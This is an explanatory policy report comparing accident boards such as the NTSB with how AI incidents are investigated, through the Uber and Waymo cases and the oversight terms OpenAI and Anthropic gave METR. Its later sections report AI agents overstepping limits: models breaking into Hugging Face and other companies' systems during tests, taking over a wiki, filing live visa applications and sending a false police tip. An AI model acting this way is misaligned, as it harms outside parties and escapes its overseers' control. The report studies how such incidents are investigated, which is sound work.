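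On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, issued a memo removing the members of every DHS advisory committee, including the board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quoted the memo's aim of "eliminating the misuse of resources". Members could reapply. Mark Green, the Republican who then chaired the House homeland security committee, argued that the department's new leaders should be able to decide the board's future, including whether to keep it. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the president of trying to fill the board with loyalists.

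The dismissals stopped the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon halfway, and it never published a report. New administrations often replace advisers, and the board was legally only an advisory committee, but its work depended on its members. When Trump later dismissed two members of the NTSB, that agency kept its staff, budget and legal duties, so its investigations continued.

In May 2025 four Democratic senators urged DHS to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Earlier that year Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who now chairs the House committee, had asked the department to review the board's structure first, because he saw no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. The administration had kept the 2021 order in force, as Greene noted that September, so it could appoint new members without Congress. It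 had announced none by November 2026, according to Hanson's *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026).

No other body has taken over the board's work. Within six days that month, Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, the FAA halted departures nationwide, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and the NSA's classified network went offline. Officials have not linked any of these failures to hackers. Microsoft wrote its own account of what went wrong, and the FAA is investigating alongside the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the suspected sites. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, accepted that such explanations might be accurate but wanted an independent body to check them and establish whether the failures were connected.

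The old board might not have taken these cases, since it never completed a review of an accidental outage. Its charter would have allowed it to review them, because the definition of a significant cyber incident depends on the harm, not on whether there was an attack. Members of Congress have proposed successors that would also cover AI, including a bipartisan House bill from November 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

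## Transport investigations of self-driving software

The NTSB has the full-time investigators and subpoena power that the cyber board lacked, and it has used them to investigate self-driving cars. Part of the software in these cars is trained on examples, so nobody has written down every rule it follows. The NTSB's completed investigation of a 2018 death in Arizona shows how a safety board handles such software. Its investigation of robotaxis that pass stopped school buses is still open.

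### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

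The system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Investigators used its logs to work out how the software had classified the woman at each moment. The table is condensed from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Path it predicted |
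|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

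The Uber vehicle's sensors detected the woman in time, but the software discarded its record of an object's past positions whenever the object's label changed. As she walked steadily across the road, the software therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing by tracking her movement if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

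The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm told the operator that it had begun. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within Uber's braking limit, and in that situation the software was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked after impact.

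The car was about 73 feet from the woman when the pause began, by a rough calculation from the logged speeds. At the braking rate Tempe police measured for this car and road, it would have stopped in about 68 feet. But brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, at around half the speed.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted.

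### The operator and her employer

The operator told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such use, and records that police obtained from streaming companies showed her account had been playing a television show throughout the drive. A cabin camera recorded her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds.

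The dashboard video was also misleading because it shows the woman only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably better than the camera. In a police test, an officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague in dark clothing when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

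Uber banned phones at the wheel and had a camera in every test car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did check, they found operators breaking the phone rule. The company caught 18 between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It had no safety division or overall safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

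Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw them. The company's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. So Uber knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to deal with it, although decades of research have found that people are poor at monitoring automation. They tend to get worse as the automation gets more reliable, because they rarely have to intervene.

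### Probable cause without the classifier

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of safeguards against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

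The statement doesn't mention the changing labels. The board reasoned that software under development is bound to make mistakes, so the danger depends on what else is there to catch them. This is a practical way to investigate learned software because investigators can show that a safeguard was missing without explaining why a model produced a particular label. But the NTSB left the labels themselves largely unexplained. It described in great detail what the software did after each one, but did not trace them back to the model or the examples Uber had trained it on.

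Listing the operator's failure before Uber's is harder to defend. The board had just explained that people do the operator's job badly and that Uber had removed most of the other protections. Uber's decisions belonged first by the reasoning Homendy later applied to the Washington collision, where the FAA's failures came before the helicopter crew's. In the board's favour, the operator was watching a show against her employer's rules, which goes beyond being drowsy or bored.

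The board criticized regulators more in its recommendations than in its list of causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Arizona did not require an application if a person sat in the car.

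The board made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing risk and to have experts review it, and it asked an association of state motor vehicle officials to urge other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish building a formal system for managing safety. Arizona hadn't changed its rules when the board voted in November 2019, 20 months after the crash. Pennsylvania, where Uber had resumed testing, had written guidance, which state officials said the crash had significantly influenced.

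### What only the companies could supply

Without Uber's help, investigators could still establish a good deal from the streaming records, the visibility tests, the damaged car and the layout of the street. A decorative brick path on the median looked like a route to the spot where the woman crossed.

The NTSB's investigators needed Uber's help to reconstruct the software's behaviour. Uber gave them the data from the whole drive and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. They also needed Uber's account of the design to establish that a new label erased an object's history and that the one-second pause was deliberate. If Uber had fallen out with the board, as Tesla did when it lost its party status that April, the board could have subpoenaed the files but would have found them much harder to understand.

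Both companies also ran simulations. Volvo tested 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its own emergency braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real Volvo and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

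Uber's simulation had no such outside check. The company reported that its software of September 2018 would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. By then Uber had stopped the software from discarding objects' histories, and it later removed the one-second pause. When testing resumed in December 2018, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on and each car carried two people. The board's report, published a year later, described software no longer in use, but its findings on supervision and regulation were much less out of date.

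### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stay stopped for these buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road.

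NHTSA acted first, opening an inquiry in October 2025 after a television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that incident, but the agency thought there had probably been others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo had to file, contains the company's own explanation. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. The rule and the new predictions were dangerous only in combination.

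Waymo owned all 3,067 affected cars, so it could fix them quickly. It installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. No collision had occurred.

At least four more violations occurred in Austin between the update and 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The district had asked Waymo to stop running while school buses were on the road, but Waymo had refused, and the NTSB couldn't order it to stop.

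### What the NTSB has found so far

The board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

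The fault that Waymo described in its recall could not have been the whole problem that morning, because the car had stopped and requested help, and a human assistant wrongly answered no. A regulator counting violations would record the same offence as in October, but a better prediction model would not have prevented this one. The board has not yet explained why the assistant said no. Possible causes include a poor image, a delay, bad training or a badly designed screen, and each would need a different remedy.

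Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, says the company's cars behave better around school buses than people do, and has pointed out that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. He may be right, but a fair comparison requires knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. Even if the cars are safer, they are worth investigating because a fault in Waymo's software, unlike one driver's bad habit, is in every car that runs it, and one good fix can remove it from all of them.

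Waymo and the school district are both parties to the investigation. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that cameras on the district's buses had recorded the violations, so investigators can check Waymo's logs against evidence that Waymo doesn't control. Investigators have also added an incident from 25 March to the case, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

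As of the start of December 2026, the NTSB had not published a probable cause or recommendations in the case. CBS News reported that the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. The safety researcher Phil Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that it could take up to 24 months.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because school buses hardly run during the summer holidays.

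Software updates pose a problem for investigators that physical wreckage does not, because they can change a fleet's behaviour overnight. A car examined in February may not act as it did in January. To test an explanation, investigators need a working copy of the old software and the sensor data from the incident. Waiting for the final report is also a bigger drawback when the product changes every few weeks, but the board has announced no urgent recommendations here.

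The NTSB is also investigating a more conventional Waymo case, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported. On 23 January a car struck a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Like Uber's simulation, this claim is useful evidence that the board should test independently.

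### Britain's inspectors

The NTSB investigates self-driving cases alongside plane crashes and derailments. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to appoint at least one specialist inspector of automated vehicle incidents. An inspector's main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risk of harm from automated vehicles authorised by the government for road use, and establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose".

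Inspectors may investigate any incident involving a self-driving vehicle that caused, or could have caused, harm to a person or damage to property. They could therefore investigate cars that pass school buses even if no collision has occurred.

Inspectors can require anyone to provide information or leave evidence untouched. They can search premises, operate the computers there, and copy what they find, or seize it if a copy is not enough. Unlike NTSB investigators, they normally need a warrant to search. People on the premises must help inspectors understand what they find, which is useful when the evidence is a log file in a proprietary format. Anyone who obstructs an inspector, ignores a demand without a reasonable excuse or knowingly gives a misleading answer can face up to two years in prison.

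The Act lets an inspector insist on interviewing a witness before the police do, even if the police suspect that witness of a crime. If a remote assistant had given a car bad guidance, for example, an inspector could question them before a detective did. Whether this makes the assistant more candid depends on who can later learn what they said. Disclosing it without authority is an offence, but ministers can make regulations that authorise disclosure and determine what courts may hear.

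Ministers will also decide by regulation whether courts may use the inspectors' reports and whether companies may comment on drafts. The Act lets a report include findings from which readers could infer blame, as long as the inspector offers no opinion on blame. It requires inspectors to report only to the transport secretary. They may publish information about their investigations unless regulations limit this, which is a much weaker guarantee of disclosure than the NTSB's public docket.

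The inspectors' independence also looks limited. They are civil servants, and the transport secretary sets their terms and is also responsible for authorising the vehicles. The sections that create the inspectors have no equivalent of the European rule that stops air accident investigators from taking instructions. An inspector might well conclude that the department should never have authorised a car, and would have to report this to the transport secretary.

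Punishment is separate from safety investigation and falls to a regulatory scheme that the government described in its 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. The scheme will investigate traffic offences by automated vehicles. It will be able to order a company to correct a fault, compensate road users or pay a penalty, and can suspend a vehicle's authorisation. The government also acknowledged that investigators may find their evidence on company servers or in a third party's cloud, behind encryption and proprietary software.

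None of this is in operation yet. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks section 61, which sets out the inspectors' purpose, as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force. Much of the detail depends on regulations still to come. In 2025 ministers were aiming to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, and they don't appear to have set a separate date for the inspectors.

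### Conditions that helped the investigators

In both American cases the responsible company was easy to identify, because Uber and Waymo ran the cars, controlled the software and kept the records. Britain will require by law that a named company answer for each authorised vehicle, and that a licensed operator be responsible for journeys without a person in charge. Investigations can still work without licensing. Uber needed no permit to test in Arizona, and the only licence involved was the human operator's ordinary driving licence. A permit would have been more useful before the crash, because it would have given the state a reason to ask how Uber supervised its staff.

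The companies kept these records because their engineers needed to know what a driving system had detected and done in order to improve it. The logs were therefore far more detailed than anything Norfolk Southern kept on its locomotives. But a company may stop collecting or keeping such data when its own needs change.

Because the cars were on public streets, investigators could check what the companies and their staff said against outside evidence. Streaming records contradicted the operator's account in Tempe, and bus cameras kept recording violations by Waymo's cars after the fix. Traffic law also settled what counted as a failure, since driving past a school bus with its stop arm out was illegal. Investigators of general-purpose AI often have no outside records and no agreed rule for what counts as a failure.

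Finally, the NTSB could send its recommendations to regulators with the power to act on them. NHTSA can act on a safety defect, and a state can refuse permission to test. Regulators don't always act, as the voluntary assessments before Tempe showed. In the Waymo case, though, NHTSA opened its inquiry three months before the NTSB did, and Waymo had already filed its recall when the NTSB began.

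## Who investigates serious AI incidents now

No public body has the NTSB's powers over general-purpose AI. When a model does something seriously wrong, the company that built it investigates and decides whether outsiders may investigate too. Outsiders it admits work under terms the company has agreed to, not under legal powers. Governments require companies to report some incidents but mostly leave the investigating to the company.

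In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while being tested. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study what the models had done. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to a longer inquiry into its own incidents.

### What companies find by themselves

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions. In July it announced that Claude models had got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a mistake had given the models access to the open internet. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth case, from January. The first review had missed those sessions, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing what it had missed, but no outsider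 could have noticed it.

Other incidents took longer to discover than they should have. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Another Anthropic model was meant to fill in a practice form but filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August.

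An AI company can also know about an incident and choose not to disclose it, whereas an airline must disclose an accident. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki and several other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, had already documented 44 similar incidents in May 2026 in which developers' AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

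### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Their 26 August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described the scope as only the last seven days. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned. OpenAI added one on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

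The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded what the models did to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. According to a New York Times article in The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought that last part was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

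OpenAI's end date is reasonable for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, because the last meaningful attack took place that day. The excluded subjects are a more serious limitation. If the NTSB had accepted similar terms after the Washington collision, it could have described what the helicopter crew did but not examined the FAA's part in the accident.

#### Whether they had the right evidence

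The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what to provide. On the first visit, planned as the only one, they received about 280 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They could not tell how much was missing, so on a second visit they took a random sample of messages the agents had sent and looked for the senders' transcripts in the first set. Transcripts for most of the relevant senders were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

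OpenAI then invited them back a third time and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They estimated that the full set covered just over 90% of the activity. Cotra told the New York Times that it was only on their last day there that they learned how the agents had organised themselves.

This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted a better report, since it could have stopped after the second visit and let the researchers publish with a warning about gaps. It also shows how much the report depended on OpenAI's goodwill. An NTSB investigator who suspects that two thirds of the records are missing can demand them, although that doesn't help if the company has already overwritten them, as happened in the East Palestine case.

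The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They had no access to the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model so that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could read a record of the behaviour but not try to reproduce it.

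#### Using a model to investigate itself

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), far more than three people could read in six days, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of the model, which it valued at about $400,000.

Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to check. It overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and Wijk called it "very credulous".

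Copies of Sol also made up about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. The NTSB asks parties, where practicable, to send people who had no direct part in the accident, and this arrangement would not meet that standard. The team had little alternative in the time available. A longer visit would have let people do more of the reading. Using another developer's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though OpenAI would presumably have hesitated to share its transcripts with a competitor's model.

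#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had the right to redact anything that was not already public. In return, the researchers could describe the general terms and state whether the redactions mattered. They reported that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report to the company had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others.

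OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers corrected errors and changed some of the emphasis and tone. They admitted in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They wrote that these concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Even honest investigators cannot remove this weakness while they need companies to invite them back, whereas the NTSB can investigate the next crash even if it has offended Boeing.

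Reactions depended on what people compared the inquiry with. OpenAI said it had set "an important precedent for the industry". A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, praised the researchers but accused OpenAI of taking credit for independence it had not granted, and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". Both have a point. No law required OpenAI to let anyone in, and the public learned a great deal because it did. But the public still has to rely on OpenAI to learn whether its safeguards were adequate or when its staff first knew of the problem.

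On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a full timeline and internal records by 1 October. He also requested its agreements with the outside investigators, MeriTalk reported.

### What METR says a full investigation needs

On 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to:

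- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- see complete transcripts, or the environments in which the incident happened
- interview staff
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training

For the most thorough investigations, METR would add experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

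At OpenAI, the researchers got the interviews and, after some delay, the transcripts. They did not get the model or the training data, and without those it is hard to work out why an incident happened. A transcript can show an agent's reasoning at each step, but not what in its training made it reason that way.

Statutory powers would help investigators get access, but wouldn't guarantee that they trace a system's mistakes back to its training. The NTSB didn't do so in the Tempe case either. METR's request to rerun the models closely resembles the NTSB's newer power to demand design data for its own simulations.

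### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's agreement with METR in September covered its own hacking incidents. It gave METR eight weeks, which the two could agree to extend. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement, under which six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA reported that METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios*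 (2026).

The table compares both sets of terms with the NTSB's powers in an aviation case.

| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, September and October | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the investigation | Invitation | Invitation | Legal duty to investigate |
| Scope | Agreed questions, and dates set by OpenAI | The hacking incidents; from October also wider risks and practices | The board decides |
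| Records | Data that OpenAI chose to supply | Broad access, except to customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Inspection of any related record, and subpoenas that courts can enforce |
| Staff | Voluntary interviews | Staff may speak freely, with the same exceptions | Voluntary interviews, or testimony under oath |
| Testing | No access to the main model | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | The board alone decides what to test and who does it |
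| Time | Six days | Eight weeks, extendable if both agree | No fixed limit, but the board must explain to Congress any report that takes over two years |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything not public | No veto, and redactions only in set categories | The board decides, after hearing the owner of any trade secret |

Anthropic's terms are much better than OpenAI's on nearly every point, and on everyday access they may be better than what the NTSB gets, because METR's staff can already know the systems and the people before an incident, while a board's investigators arrive after an accident. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. But the law requires banks to accept examiners, while nothing public suggests that Anthropic has given up the right to end its agreement with METR.

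METR is also the only organisation with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

Evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR relies on donations. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, and will pay it directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms in this role should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The NTSB accepts help from people with far stronger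 interests, but it does the analysis itself, whereas an evaluator with commercial ties would write the conclusions.

If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the inquiry, they ended in early November. On 5 December, METR's front page featured its OpenAI investigation and several other studies, but no findings on the Anthropic incidents. The wait isn't long by the standards of accident investigation, but an invited investigation has no reporting deadlines like those in Annex 13.

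### The redactions of November

METR has finished one large study at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this study was separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

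METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR warned, in a statement republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public would therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

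Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

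That argument is stronger than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy, and a public board would face it too, because competitors would read any report that explained exactly how a company had sped up its research. But a board could assess the danger independently, whereas here Anthropic decided which evidence about itself was too dangerous to publish.

The study began before the October arrangement and ran under older terms, so the redactions don't show that Anthropic broke its newer promise. But they do raise the question of how narrowly Anthropic will interpret the categories it has named for redaction. Those include customer data, privileged material and details of architecture, but no general category for information that might help a competitor. METR's report on the hacking incidents could be the first real test of this.

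### What companies have to report

Outsiders can ask to investigate only the incidents they know about. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told the New York Times that he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary. Reporting is voluntary for most incidents in the United States, but California has a mandatory rule.

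#### California

California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

The law's definition of a critical incident probably explains why. Critical incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, but only if they result in death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurts nobody and does far less damage than that meets none of these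 criteria.

The remaining category, which doesn't require any harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Someone could argue that the July incident belongs here, but the last condition depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies it.

Aviation largely avoids this problem because operators must report a list of incidents even if nobody was hurt. GovAI recommends that AI rules also cover near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. The intrusion at Hugging Face was more than a near miss by almost any ordinary definition, but it still fell below California's threshold.

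#### The European Union

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. GovAI points out that a notification does not trigger an independent investigation, and that developers have no routine duty to share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the Act. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do so. These powers are closer to METR's list than anything in American law, but they exist to check compliance and assess risks. The Commission also decides whether to use them, whereas Annex 13 makes a safety inquiry compulsory after a serious air accident.

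#### Washington

In October the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. The task force's demands were not based on a statute, since by early December Congress had passed none of the bills that followed the incidents.

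The next day three federal agencies, including CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. According to Hoefer, they define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's restrictions or human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The Hugging Face break-in would easily qualify as a control incident, and the visa applications probably would too.

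The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The companies would still investigate themselves, and they may decline to do any of this.

By mid-October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had also signed an agreement at the White House to accept independent evaluations. The agreement is voluntary, like the agencies' practices. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry. The commission can compel companies to produce records, but it is an enforcement agency, so engineers have good reason to be careful about what they tell it.

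Hoefer has the same worry about the new reports to Washington. A candid account of what failed, and of what the engineers knew at the time, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. No rule like the NTSB's keeps a METR report or a company's own review out of evidence. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Until such protection exists, a company's lawyers have a sound reason to keep both the investigation and the report narrow.

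## Proposals for an algorithms or AI safety board

Companies now decide whether outsiders may investigate their AI incidents, and on what terms. Since 2016, people have proposed giving investigators legal powers so that they don't need a company's permission. The early proposals covered almost any harmful algorithm, while the two bills that reached Congress in the autumn of 2026 deal mainly with cyberattacks.

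### Shneiderman's board

The idea goes back to Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studies how people use software. In *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (2016), he began with a recent driverless car crash and argued that algorithms in health care, financial trading and communications posed similar dangers. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* reported that he called for a "National Algorithm Safety Board" in a lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London on 30 May 2017.

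Shneiderman wanted three kinds of oversight. Under planning oversight, reviewers would examine an important algorithm before anyone used it, much as a zoning board examines a building plan. Continuous monitoring would follow the algorithm in use, and the slides for his lecture *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017) gave the Federal Reserve as an example. Retrospective analysis, modeled on the NTSB, would explain failures.

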